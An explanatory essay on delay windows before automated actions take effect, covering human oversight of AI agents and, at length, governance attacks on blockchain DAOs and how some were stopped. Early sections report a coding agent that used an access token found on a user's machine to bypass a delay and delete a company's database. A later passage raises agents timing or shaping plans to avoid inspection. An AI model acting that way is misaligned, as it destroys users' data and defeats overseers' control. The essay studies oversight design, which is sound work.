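# Delay windows on automated actions: does anyone use the time they buy?

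## What is a delay window, and what must happen before it closes?

A delay window is a fixed period between when an action is announced and when it takes effect, during which somebody can still stop it. Governments impose such waits on company mergers and trials of new drugs, and some blockchain organisations write them into the code that spends their money. Software companies have begun to apply them to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, using tools such as email accounts, databases and payment systems. The action still goes ahead unless somebody uses the wait to stop it.

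Suppose an AI agent is tidying a company's cloud storage and, at two in the afternoon, orders the deletion of the customer database. The hosting service accepts the order, holds it for four hours and emails the engineer on duty. If she cancels the order before six, the company keeps the database. If she doesn't read the email by then, the service deletes the database at six instead of two.

Something similar happened in April 2026, but without the four hours. On 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent did this with a single command, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The hosting company, Railway, already delayed such deletions for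 48 hours when they were made through its dashboard, according to Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But the agent used an access token it had found on the user's machine to send its command directly to the programming interface, which ran deletions immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay there too. Abdelwahab recommends making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

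### Why hold an action instead of approving it first?

The obvious alternative to a delay window is to have a person approve each action before the agent takes it, which works when the agent takes only a few actions a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, concludes that as agents' chains of action grow longer "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that close supervision can also undermine the reason for deploying agents, which is that they work on their own.

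The opposite approach is to let the agent act and undo its mistakes afterwards. This often works for files and databases, which a company can restore from snapshots. Devvret Rishi, whose company Rubrik sells a "rewind" feature for this purpose, told IT Brew in *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing actions afterwards will not be enough where an irreversible action, such as an email to a third party or a financial transaction, leaves an unacceptable risk.

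A delay sits between the two. It suits actions that are hard to reverse and rare enough for somebody to look at them. The agent doesn't have to stop all its work during the delay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes software that traces which planned steps depend on the held action and carries on with the rest. A person who wants to examine every held action still has as much to read as before, but any action they don't read goes ahead.

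*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It argues that the usual models of oversight suit systems with identifiable points at which a person can step in, and that agents acting continuously have no such points, so people should set the rules before the agent starts. A delay window partly answers this by creating a point of intervention, but only for the kinds of action that somebody listed in advance. Many small unlisted actions can add up to harm without ever entering the queue.

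### The five steps

Between the start of a delay and an intervention, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the pending action.
2. That person reads what it is.
3. They understand what it would do.
4. They have the authority to stop it.
5. They act before the window closes.

Each can fail in its own way. Noticing depends heavily on the kind of action. If a deletion takes the database offline at once and delays only the final erasure, customers will start phoning and somebody will surely notice. A payment scheduled for six o'clock gives no such sign before it goes out.

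People read things without understanding them more often than one might expect. The command that deleted the PocketOS database identified its target only by a string of letters and digits. An engineer who read the whole command could have learned that it would delete a storage volume, but not that a business ran on that volume. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposes that before a consequential action, such as a very large transaction or firing someone, the AI must get approval from a person who understands the reasons, drawbacks and benefits. The AI might have to teach the person the background and then quiz them. That would probably work, and it shows that understanding an action takes much longer than clicking to approve it.

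The last two steps concern the power to stop the job. An engineer who sees the problem may lack permission to cancel it, and permission alone may not be enough. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes a category for cases in which someone recognises the problem and tries to stop the agent or take over, but fails to restore human control. Because such attempts can fail, the Singapore report requires the means of stopping an agent to be outside the agent's reach.

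Other papers divide these requirements differently. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues (2024) require an overseer to have causal power, epistemic access (being able to know what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two cover most of the five steps. Fitting intentions, or wanting to do the job properly, are easy to overlook in a list of steps, but they belong to the fifth. A person can fully understand what is wrong with a payment, have a cancel button in front of her, and still decide that it is somebody else's business. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a similar set of conditions (usable evidence, time, authority and a means of changing the outcome) and adds that without them approval becomes largely a formality.

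Because each step presupposes the one before, the chance of an intervention is a product. With the vertical bar standing for "given that":

P(intervention) = P(notices) × P(reads | notices) × P(understands | reads) × P(has authority | understands) × P(acts in time | has authority)

This holds even if the steps are not independent, because each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. If the engineer notices the email only ten minutes before six, she is less likely to understand it in time, and the formula uses that lower probability.

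If each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time, an invented but generous figure, the process stops about 59% of bad actions (0.9⁵) and misses about two in five. If the chance of noticing falls to 10% and the other four stay at 90%, the process stops only 6.6%. Perfecting those four steps would raise that only to 10%, because a product of chances can't exceed its smallest factor. The company would therefore gain little by spending money on clearer explanations or a better cancel button while few people open the email.

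The same arithmetic shows when a longer delay helps. Suppose one person opens the queue once a day, at nine in the morning, and agents schedule actions evenly around the clock. A four-hour window then has a one-in-six chance of including nine o'clock. With the other steps still at 90%, the chance of intervention is about 11%. A 24-hour window always includes nine o'clock, which raises the chance to 66%. Extending the window to 48 hours or a week doesn't make the person any more likely to notice the action. A longer delay helps only with steps that were failing for lack of time. If the notice goes to the mailbox of someone who has left the company, no window is long enough. If the engineer lacks the authority to cancel, extra hours help only if she can use them to reach a manager who has it.

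### What happens if nobody answers

Everything so far assumes that the action proceeds by default, meaning that it takes effect when the window closes unless someone has stopped it. An action that is blocked by default waits until someone approves it, however long that takes. The idea of a timed veto is much older than AI agents. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) includes it at level six of a ten-level scale of automation, where the computer gives a person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out.

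Many tools for AI agents take the blocking approach. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a research system for supervising agents, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system always waits for the user's approval before uploading a file but never before scrolling a page. For actions labelled "maybe", a second language model judges whether to ask. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an approval step that can pause an agent's task for months without keeping the agent running.

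A time limit alone doesn't determine whether an unanswered action goes ahead. PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026) recommends setting a window after which the system rejects an unanswered proposal. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer between agents and the systems they act on. After a person approves a suspended action, the software checks it again against the current rules and circumstances, a sensible precaution because these may have changed during the wait.

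If actions proceed by default, harmful ones go through when the reviewer is absent. Blocking them by default prevents this, but it also holds up harmless actions. People then complain, and the quickest remedy is to rubber-stamp the queue, approving every action without examining it. Alert fatigue, the decline in attention to warnings that comes from receiving many that need no action, also makes rubber-stamping more likely. Blocking therefore protects against an absent reviewer, but much less well against one who approves actions without reading them, as users of AI agents do when approval prompts pile up.

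A message that arrives after the payment has been sent fits neither default. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that when an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the exchange is notification, not control.

### How to tell whether anyone looked

Two rates measure how people use a delay window. The review rate is the share of pending actions that a person examines before the window closes. The intervention rate is the share of all pending actions that a person stops or changes. If an office has 1,000 pending actions in a month and its staff examine 400 and cancel two, its review rate is 40% and its intervention rate is 0.2%.

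The second figure is easier to collect but easy to misread. A low intervention rate may be a sign of neglect, but it may also mean that nearly all the actions were harmless, or that review deters people, as when someone doesn't submit a false payment because they know the finance team reads every one. Here are three imaginary offices, each with 1,000 pending actions and two interventions.

| Office | Actions that staff examine | Harmful actions in the queue | Harmful actions that staff stop | Harmful actions that take effect |
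|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody much looks | 50 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Little to find | 950 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Review deters | 950 | 2 (40 before review began) | 2 | 0 |

Evaluators cannot tell these offices apart by counting interventions or checking for a review screen. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that they instead measure detection, time, mental load and the quality of interventions.

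Time spent per item is the easiest evidence to collect. A reviewer who approves a long database change in four seconds has not read it, but a longer time doesn't prove that they did, because the change can stay open on screen while they are away. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that shrink while the approval rate stays the same, or that fail to grow as the agent's work becomes more complex. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that measures tend to become less useful once people treat them as targets.

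Seeded test cases are harder to game. The organisation plants a harmful action in the queue and sees whether anyone catches it. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted actions canaries. Tsipursky, in *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, describes a version for purchasing, in which a simulated agent presents a convincing order and then quietly changes one of its terms. A handful of tests is enough to reveal a window that nobody uses, because reviewers who catch nine harmful actions in ten would miss three in a row only about once in a thousand times. Distinguishing a catch rate of 80% from one of 90% takes closer to a hundred tests. Canaries must look like ordinary business, and where actions proceed by default, the system must quietly cancel any canary that nobody catches.

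Some harmful actions that take effect are obvious, such as deleting a database. Others, such as paying a slightly inflated invoice, may never be noticed, so a count of known cases will understate the failures. Auditing a random sample of the actions that took effect gives a fairer count. In the first office, such an audit would find about four harmful actions in every hundred.

An audit is even more important because review can shift harm to unreviewed actions as well as prevent it. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could choose its plans, explanations or timing accordingly. The reviewed part of the queue would then appear safe while the rest became more harmful.

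All this evidence identifies the first office, but it does not distinguish the second from the third. Staff in both spend the same time on review, catch the same planted actions and let no harmful ones through. To tell these two apart, one must know how many harmful actions people submitted before review began, or how many they submit in a similar office without it. An organisation that introduces its agents and its delay window on the same day will have no earlier period to compare.

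## How did harmful proposals pass through waiting periods in blockchain organisations?

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) runs its approval queue in public, while most organisations keep theirs private. Its members vote with tokens, which in most cases anyone can buy. Their decisions are carried out by code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. Many DAOs govern lending or trading services that run on the same blockchain. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on DAOs, cites an estimate that these organisations control more than $30 billion.

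A DAO's failures are unusually easy to reconstruct because the ledger preserves every proposal, vote and payment. Anyone can work out afterwards how long a harmful proposal was public and how many votes went against it. But the ledger doesn't record who read the proposal, so a DAO's review rate can only be inferred.

### The path of a proposal

A proposal consists of a description in ordinary language and the code that will run if the proposal passes. The documentation of Compound, a lending service whose voting code many other DAOs have reused, describes a typical process. Someone with at least 25,000 votes submits the proposal, which then waits two days for review. Other DAOs call this stage a warm-up or voting delay. When it ends, the software records how many votes each member has, and members vote for three days. If a majority is in favour and the proposal has at least 400,000 votes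 (its quorum, the minimum it needs to be valid), it enters a timelock, which is code that prevents an approved action from running until a set time has passed.

During the warm-up, members can read a bad proposal and rally opposition, and during the vote they can vote against it. Once it reaches the timelock, voting is over, so either somebody with the power to cancel it must do so or users must withdraw their money before it runs. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, treat this chance to withdraw as a main purpose of the delay.

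A DAO's quorum rule blocks proposals by default, because a proposal fails if too few members support it. The rule protects the DAO only if it takes several people to reach the quorum. When one person can buy enough votes to reach it alone, the proposal passes unless other members vote against it, so in practice the action proceeds by default.

A few DAOs openly let some proposals pass unless enough members vote against them. Lido and Frax Finance, two of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, have this type of vote. Only trusted people can start one, because otherwise an attacker could wear members out by making them vet one bad proposal after another. By contrast, half of the 48 vote off the blockchain, where voting is free, and rely on a small group of key-holders to carry out the result, so a proposal has no effect unless they act.

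### BarnBridge: seven days and no votes against

BarnBridge is the clearest case because it had every stage of the path. It lent its users' money on other platforms and paid them a return that was either fixed or varied with the market. According to Revoke.cash's *BarnBridge Governance Attack* (2026), it closed in 2023 and that year settled a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, for more than $1.7 million. But its programs stayed on the blockchain, and so did the permissions many users had given them to move USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, out of their wallets.

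In July 2026 an attacker spent about $600 on BarnBridge's voting tokens. Few other people still had tokens locked up for voting, so this bought about 43% of the voting power, according to *~$1.35M Lost* (2026), an analysis by the security company BlockSec. The attacker then submitted a proposal that looked like a routine upgrade. It went through a two-day warm-up, a three-day vote and a two-day queue, and nobody voted against it. When it took effect on 15 July, it gave the attacker control of the programs that still had the old permissions. Within about 12 minutes, some 50 users had lost a total of roughly $776,000.

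The other members could have won that vote. The attacker's 43% of the voting power narrowly met the 40% quorum, but the proposal also needed 60% of the votes cast. Opposing votes from about 29% of the total voting power, or half of what the other members held, would have defeated it. At the price the attacker paid, that many votes would have cost about $400 in tokens, if someone had bought and locked them up in time.

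Each victim had the authority and the time to protect their own wallet without a vote, by withdrawing the old permission during those seven days or in the years before. The first step, noticing the proposal, failed because people who had stopped using BarnBridge years earlier had no reason to look at its proposals.

Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers*, another security company's summary of that summer's attacks, gives a different explanation. It counts at least seven takeovers between June and early August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million, and claims that all of them shared the same failures, including "no delay between a proposal passing and executing".

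That is wrong about BarnBridge, and a reader who relied on the summary would recommend a timelock that BarnBridge already had. BlockSec's step-by-step trace of the attack on the ledger shows the attacker queuing the proposal, waiting out the two-day delay and then executing it. In its own discussion of missing timelocks, Blockaid names only two of the seven attacks, those on BonkDAO and a small token called Token of Power. The claim is certainly true of Token of Power, where a single transaction on 9 June created, passed and executed the proposal, leaving no time for anyone to step in.

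BlockSec proposes a better remedy, which is for a DAO that is closing down to first remove its voting system's power over money and permissions. BarnBridge's quorum was a share of the tokens locked for voting, so as members left, fewer tokens were needed to reach it.

According to Revoke.cash, Blockaid publicly warned about the proposals shortly before the theft and urged users to withdraw their permissions. Blockaid itself says only that it warned people before the theft "was publicly confirmed", so the theft may already have begun. The warning went out on X and Telegram, where former customers of a defunct service were unlikely to be following news about it. Blockaid also flagged a second proposal, still in the queue, that threatened users' holdings of four other currencies. The delay gave those users some time to respond, if the news reached them.

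### Synthetify: an attacker tests whether anyone is there

Synthetify, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, fell into debt after the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, and its DAO, too, had been inactive since that December. In 2023 an attacker bought more voting tokens than the DAO's biggest holders had, then tested whether anyone was paying attention.

According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker submitted more than 20 spam proposals over two months, each open to voting for seven days. Nobody else voted on any of them. In October the attacker hid a transfer of the DAO's funds in another proposal, which also passed unopposed. Blockworks' *DAO on Solana loses $230K after ‘attack proposal’ goes unnoticed* (2023) reports that there were only ten proposals, nine of them empty, and that members noticed the theft after the money had gone to Tornado Cash, a service that obscures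 where cryptocurrency came from.

The attacker was in effect using empty proposals to test whether the other members would respond. If those members together had a 14% chance of voting on any given proposal, 20 in a row would go without a response less than one time in 20 (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 20 week-long votes with no response, many of them overlapping, the attacker could therefore be fairly confident that the true chance was below 14%. Members might have seen no point in voting on an empty proposal, but nobody voted on the one containing the transfer either.

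Synthetify's members could have learned the same thing for free from the same public record, by counting how many recent proposals had drawn a vote from someone other than their author. Any DAO can make this check.

*Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes members' silence to a lack of documentation on how to take part. That seems a weak explanation for an organisation that had been inactive for ten months, since documentation doesn't bring back people who have left. Anatoly Yakovenko, a co-founder of Solana, argued that DAOs need councils with the power to veto. When Blockworks asked him whether a council would have stopped a proposal that nobody had noticed, he replied that the council should be paid to pay attention.

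### Tornado Cash: members approve what they recognise

Tornado Cash is itself run by a DAO, which an attacker also took over in May 2023. This time the members did vote. The attacker bought some voting tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the members had already accepted. They accepted this one too, but it differed in a way that let the attacker replace its code after the vote. The new code let the attacker withdraw the DAO's own tokens.

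Feichtinger and colleagues attribute the approval to the resemblance. The votes don't show how many members read the code and how many only recognised its outline. The harmful code wasn't there yet, so even a careful reader had to spot an unfamiliar feature and work out what somebody might do with it later. Members didn't understand what they were approving, and more days of voting would have done little to change that. It would have been more useful to check, at execution, that the code about to run matched the code members had approved.

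Matching a proposal's description to its code is hard even when nobody is trying to deceive. Ma and colleagues collected more than 120,000 proposals from some 16,000 DAOs and used language models, among other tools, to compare the descriptions with the code. Only 34% of the proposals they examined described what the code would do at all, and fewer than a third of those, or about one in ten of all the proposals examined, did so completely.

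The same researchers tried their methods on 13 recent attacks and detected every one. But they also found that more than 60% of the proposals they examined lacked a description and code that matched. Most of those were presumably harmless, so warning members about every one would soon cause alert fatigue. A DAO would first have to make clear descriptions compulsory, so that mismatches became rare enough to be a useful warning sign.

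Members may not even be able to read their own votes. For more than three months in 2021, a bug in Tally, a widely used voting website, recorded votes against proposals as votes in favour. Voters didn't notice because the details of each transaction were so hard to read. Feichtinger and colleagues know of no evidence that the bug changed a result, but anyone who had used Tally to oppose a harmful proposal in that time would have helped it to pass.

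### Beanstalk: what the developers saw the day before

Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to stay worth one dollar, lost its reserves on 17 April 2022. The attacker's proposal had been public since the day before, so someone might have been able to stop it. Blockaid describes the attacker borrowing a majority of the votes and pushing the proposal through in a single transaction. Fortune's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022) reported that emptying the account took 13 seconds.

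Beanstalk's rules allowed a proposal to be executed after a full voting period, or through an emergency route once it was at least 24 hours old and had two-thirds of the votes, as Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* explains. On 16 April the attacker submitted one proposal to hand over Beanstalk's assets and another to donate about $250,000 worth of its currency to Ukraine. A little over a day later, the attacker took out a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker used roughly $1 billion to acquire two-thirds of the votes and executed the theft at once.

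Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* attributes the attack to a lack of execution delay, but also mentions a one-day delay. Both statements are correct because a day had to pass between submission and emergency execution, but after that the proposal could be executed as soon as it won the vote.

At Beanstalk's town hall soon after the theft, the three developers who had created the system said they had seen both proposals the day before it happened. These were the first proposals that the development team hadn't known about in advance, and the developers found them "a little bit weird". The code of one was readable on Etherscan, a website for inspecting the blockchain, and it did send money to Ukraine. They assumed the other was a duplicate of the same donation. They believed their voting system was secure against this kind of attack and gave the proposals no more thought.

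The public record on 16 April contained both proposals, the address that had submitted them and readable code for the harmless one. Nobody could have predicted the outcome from the vote count, because the attacker hadn't yet taken out the loan that would supply the votes. The best evidence available was the developers' suspicion, which they had a day before the harmful proposal passed.

They also had the power to act. After the theft they used their owners' privileges to pause Beanstalk and remove its voting system, and nothing in their account suggests that these steps would have worked less well a day earlier. They noticed the proposals in time, but they didn't understand what the second one would do, and they accepted the innocent explanation by default. It would have helped to have a rule that an unexplained proposal counts as dangerous until somebody has read its code.

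The mistake cost about $76 million by Beanstalk's count. The analytics company PeckShield's figure of $182 million includes Beanstalk's own currency, which lost most of its value in the attack.

### BonkDAO: no time after the vote

BonkDAO manages the treasury of BONK, a cryptocurrency on Solana. On 30 June 2026, someone submitted a proposal that promised rewards to members who voted for it. The proposal would also move 4.43 trillion BONK, worth around $20 million, to an attacker's address.

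Halborn's *Explained* calls the transfer a "hidden clause". Rekt's anonymously written *BonkDAO* reports that the proposal's page openly listed it as one of only two actions, with the exact amount. Most likely, the sales pitch left out the transfer but the list of actions showed it. A member who read the list would have needed no technical knowledge to see that something was wrong.

The attacker spent about $4.4 million on BONK, mostly over the Fourth of July weekend. This bought just over 1% of the supply, which was all the quorum required. The votes went in on 6 July. When voting closed that morning, the transfer ran immediately because BonkDAO had set the delay after a successful vote to zero seconds. BonkDAO estimated the loss at $20 million in a statement quoted in The Block's *BonkDAO loses $20 million following 'malicious governance proposal' attack* (2026). Rekt gives $19.3 million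 and Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) gives $20.5 million, but both report the same number of tokens, so the difference is probably due to the price used.

Rekt's figures include about 711 million votes against the proposal, so somebody evidently opposed it, whatever their reason. This casts doubt on Rekt's claim that nobody caught the transfer in six days. But the attacker had 882 billion votes, more than 1,200 times as many. At the price the attacker paid, the opposing votes represented about $3,500 worth of tokens, and stopping the proposal would have taken millions of dollars' worth.

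Members who read the proposal before 6 July also had a fair excuse for ignoring it. It was far short of its quorum, and proposals without support fail even if nobody opposes them. The vote was the first sign that this one would pass, and by then there was no time left. Something similar happened at Compound in July 2024. Pahari and colleagues found that 82% of the votes for a disputed proposal arrived in the last 34 minutes. Members can therefore have only minutes to see the danger, even when voting is open for days.

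Some DAOs have rules to prevent late votes from passing a proposal before opponents can respond. Three of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal during the last day of voting. A timelock also deals with this problem because it starts after the result is known.

BonkDAO publicly acknowledged the theft just over eight hours after the vote closed. A one-day timelock would have covered those eight hours, provided that somebody had the power to cancel the transfer. The response might have been slower with a timelock, though, because a transfer waiting in a queue is much less noticeable than $20 million disappearing.

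### Would a longer wait have helped?

Whether extra time would have helped depends on which of the five steps failed first and whether that time would have come before or after the vote.

| Case | Time in public view | First step to fail | Would a longer wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarnBridge (2026) | 7 days, 2 of them after the vote | Noticing | Perhaps, since a warning was spreading around the time of the theft |
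| Synthetify (2023) | 7 days of voting | Noticing | No, after two months of proposals that drew no response |
| Tornado Cash (2023) | A full vote | Understanding | Not without a second look at the code after the vote |
| Beanstalk (2022) | About 1 day, none of it after the vote | Understanding | Probably, if it came after the vote, because the borrowed votes would have alarmed the developers |
| BonkDAO (2026) | 6 days, none of them after the vote | Acting in time | Yes, if it came after the vote and somebody could cancel |

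The BonkDAO row is the most debatable. Members who noticed the proposal had no chance to act once the threat was clear, unlike at BarnBridge. But most of the 18,000 members probably never noticed it, so one could reasonably group it with BarnBridge.

### How common are these weaknesses?

Five cases that went wrong can't show how often delay windows fail. Feichtinger and colleagues gathered 28 attacks and other incidents from news reports, audits and conversations with experts. In 14 of them, somebody acquired or already held enough tokens to sway a vote. Nine exploited people's behaviour or the websites they used, nine exploited faults in code, and four involved buying votes without buying the tokens. Eight incidents fit more than one category. The security audits they examined dealt almost entirely with faults in code, so a DAO could pass its audit and still be as exposed as BonkDAO. No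 one has counted the harmful proposals that members voted down, so there is no way to calculate a success rate.

In the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues sampled in 2024, holders used an average of about 5% of all tokens in the last five votes. The figure was under 1% at Arbitrum and 47% at Curve. One reason for low turnout is that voting on a blockchain usually costs a fee, which is a greater burden for people with few tokens.

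Turnout doesn't measure how many members review proposals, because some read them without voting and others vote without reading. One careful holder may also own more tokens than a thousand inattentive ones. But turnout does affect the cost of an attack, because an attacker has to outvote only the tokens used to vote.

Pahari and colleagues studied the design of 48 DAOs with the largest treasuries in May 2024 by reading their code and documentation. Nine of the 24 that voted on the blockchain had no delay between passing a proposal and executing it, and the rest had delays of one to three days. In 15 of the 48, nobody could veto a harmful proposal or refuse to carry it out. Seven of those 15 also had votes that anyone could buy and no protection against a last-minute rush of votes.

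Some of this will have changed since 2024. Compound, for example, has appointed a vetoer, a person or committee with the power to cancel a proposal before it executes. But the study left out any DAO that hadn't held a vote in the previous six months, which excluded organisations as dormant as BarnBridge, where an attack is cheapest. A vetoer also helps only if they are watching. Yuan Finance had a vetoer when an attacker's proposal passed, but the vetoer didn't cancel it.

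## How were some attacks on blockchain organisations stopped in time?

Some attacks fail, even against organisations as quiet as BarnBridge. Early on 4 February 2026, someone submitted a proposal to replace two of the core programs of hyUSD, a dollar token on the Reserve platform, with code whose source they hadn't published. The token had been dormant for more than a year. If the proposal had passed, the attacker could have taken about $80,000 of users' money, as well as the RSR (Reserve's voting token) that holders had staked (locked up) on hyUSD.

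According to Hypernative's *How Reserve Secures a DTF Ecosystem Built on Decentralized Control* (2026), an alert appeared in the Slack workspace of ABC Labs, the company that develops Reserve's software. Its staff looked up the proposer's address and the new code on Etherscan, concluded that the proposal was an attack and warned Reserve's Telegram group. RSR holders then staked enough tokens against the proposal to outweigh the attacker, who withdrew within 24 hours. Hypernative sells the alert system, so it has an interest in crediting it, though its account quotes Reserve's director of engineering.

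ABC Labs previously ran its own bot, which announced each new proposal on Slack but not what the proposal would do. The current system ranks proposals by how much damage they could cause. Critical proposals also trigger a louder alert through PagerDuty, a service for reaching engineers on duty, and an engineer reviews every alert. Unlike Beanstalk's developers, ABC Labs also has a rule for unannounced proposals. It expects proposers to discuss major proposals on the forum first, so it treats any that skip this step as higher-risk from the start.

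This works only if there are few enough alerts for people to read. ABC Labs expects the number of DAOs on Reserve to grow from dozens to hundreds or thousands, and doesn't think people could keep watching them all.

### A tip-off from a blackmailer

Indexed Finance offered cryptocurrency index funds until a theft in 2021 ended most of its activity. By November 2023 its developers had moved on and nobody was on duty, but about $90,000 remained in its treasury. On 16 November an attacker bought about $4,000 worth of voting tokens, enough to meet the quorum, and submitted an untitled proposal to take the money. Voting was open for two days.

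According to Blockworks' *Blackmail thwarts $90K ‘hostile governance attack’ on DAO*, someone who noticed the attack demanded a share of the proceeds in return for keeping quiet. When the attacker apparently refused, the blackmailer told Laurence Day, a former contributor to Indexed. In the last few hours of voting, Day asked his 30,000 followers on X to vote against the proposal, which lost by a margin of about $90 worth of tokens.

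If the attacker had paid the blackmailer, Indexed would probably have lost its treasury, as Synthetify had a month earlier. There was also an easier way to stop the proposal. The attacker had sold their tokens before voting ended, and Feichtinger and colleagues point out that this left them with too few votes to sponsor a proposal, so anyone could have cancelled theirs. Nobody did, perhaps because nobody realised they could.

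### Attackers with votes in reserve

The defenders of hyUSD and Indexed won by outvoting the attacker, which is risky when they don't know how many votes the attacker has. Moonwell, a lending service, faced this problem in March 2026. Within 11 minutes, an attacker spent $1,808 on 40 million voting tokens, submitted a proposal and voted it past its quorum. The Block's *DeFi lender Moonwell faces governance attack* (2026) reported that the proposal would hand over control of seven lending markets holding about $1.08 million.

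Blockful, a company that researches the security of DAO voting, called the proposal "clearly an attack" the next day. It could tell because the contract that would take control of the markets already contained the transactions needed to empty them. By Thursday, 68% of the votes cast were against the proposal. But Blockful warned that the attacker might have more tokens in other wallets, ready to vote at the last moment, according to DL News' *How an attacker spent just $1,808 to hold an entire crypto project*. It urged Moonwell to use its "Break Glass Guardian" rather than rely on the vote. The guardian was a multisig, a wallet that several people control jointly, with emergency power to move control of the markets out of the attacker's reach.

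Both articles appeared before voting closed on the Friday. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell loses $8.7 million to fourth exploit in less than a year*, from August, lists "a $1 million governance attack in March" among the earlier exploits. The $1 million could be the amount stolen or the amount at risk. The March attack is therefore good evidence that outsiders can spot an attack within a day, but not that anyone stopped it.

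Blockful's fear was reasonable, because a disputed proposal had passed this way at Compound in July 2024. Proposal 289 would have moved 499,000 of Compound's COMP tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment scheme run by the Golden Boys, a group led by a large investor known only as Humpy. Members had already rejected two earlier versions, and each drew fewer opposing votes than the one before. Pahari and colleagues suggest that voters expected the third to fail too and didn't bother to vote.

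The group also had far more votes than its opponents knew. On Compound's forum, people estimated that it held around 325,000 tokens. Pahari and colleagues traced more than 680,000, most of which 29 wallets had bought through exchanges over the previous four months. The group had borrowed about another 118,000 from Compound's own lending service. It held back most of these votes until the last 34 minutes and cast the final one eight minutes before the close. Unchained reported the result as 682,191 to 633,636. The opponents lost by fewer than 49,000 votes, but they had only minutes to find more, and tokens bought after voting opened didn't count.

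### What the two days bought at Compound

After the vote, the proposal went into Compound's two-day timelock, and Compound had no vetoer at the time. Unchained's *Compound Governance Attackers Agree to Cancel Proposal in Exchange for Staking Product* reported that delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, quickly drafted two proposals to defend against such takeovers. But a new proposal at Compound takes seven days, so neither could have taken effect until about five days after the money was due to move.

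So they negotiated. On 29 July, the day after the vote closed, Compound's head of business development, Bryan Colligan, published an offer that Humpy had asked for in return for cancelling the proposal (Haig, *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*). Compound would create a product to pay 30% of Compound's reserves each year to people who staked COMP, in proportion to their stake. The DAO would control this product, whereas the Golden Boys would have controlled the one in Proposal 289.

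CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reported that Humpy missed the first deadline for withdrawing the proposal but wrote on the forum that he "fully approves" the idea. By 30 July, blockchain records showed that the transfer would not go ahead, according to The Block's *Compound reaches truce with crypto whale Humpy after controversial vote* (2024). The timelock gave the two sides time to make a deal, but the deal depended on Humpy's consent.

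Indexed Finance's members had more leverage when a second attacker arrived on 22 November 2023. This attacker bought more tokens than the first, and there weren't enough votes to defeat the new proposal. But a day earlier, the members, fearing a repeat of the first attack, had proposed moving the treasury into a contract that nobody controlled, where the money would stay locked forever. The attacker had bought tokens too late to vote on that proposal, so the members could lock the money away before the attacker could take it.

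Neither side wanted that, so they bargained through messages attached to blockchain transactions. The attacker withdrew the proposal in return for about $10,000, paid through an escrow contract. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute Indexed's escape to luck in the first attack and an unorthodox proposal in the second. I think the outcome also puts other DAOs at risk, because voting tokens can be resold after an attack. The second attacker may well have made a profit, which gives others a reason to try.

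### Someone with the power to refuse

A vetoer can stop an attack without extra votes or the attacker's consent. Pahari and colleagues looked at ten attacks made by buying tokens, taken from Feichtinger and colleagues' list. Five failed, and they write that in each a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. At Venus, for example, a proposal to take over the treasury won a majority of the votes, but the vetoer cancelled it. Among the five attacks that succeeded, they mention a vetoer only at Yuan Finance. If there were no others, five of the six attacks that someone could block failed, and the remaining four all succeeded.

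Indexed Finance is an exception to this pattern because it kept most of its money without a vetoer. If it is one of the five failures, the count becomes four out of five with a trusted party and one out of five without. The difference is still large, but it rests on ten cases, and DAOs that appoint a vetoer may also have more attentive members.

Yuan's vetoer failed to act, and Pahari and colleagues conclude from this that vetoers must know about every open proposal and identify the harmful ones before those execute. Their conclusion assumes that the vetoer missed the proposal, but the vetoer may have seen it and misjudged it.

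The main objection to vetoers is that they centralise power, because they can cancel any other action as well as a theft. The Venus vetoer overruled a majority of the votes. That seems easy to defend when an attacker has bought the majority to empty the treasury, but Compound's case was less clear, and a vetoer would have had to decide whether Proposal 289 was a theft. Michael Lewellen of the security firm OpenZeppelin called it an apparent attempt to steal funds. Humpy replied that the arrangement didn't permit stealing, and thanked the holders who had voted for it.

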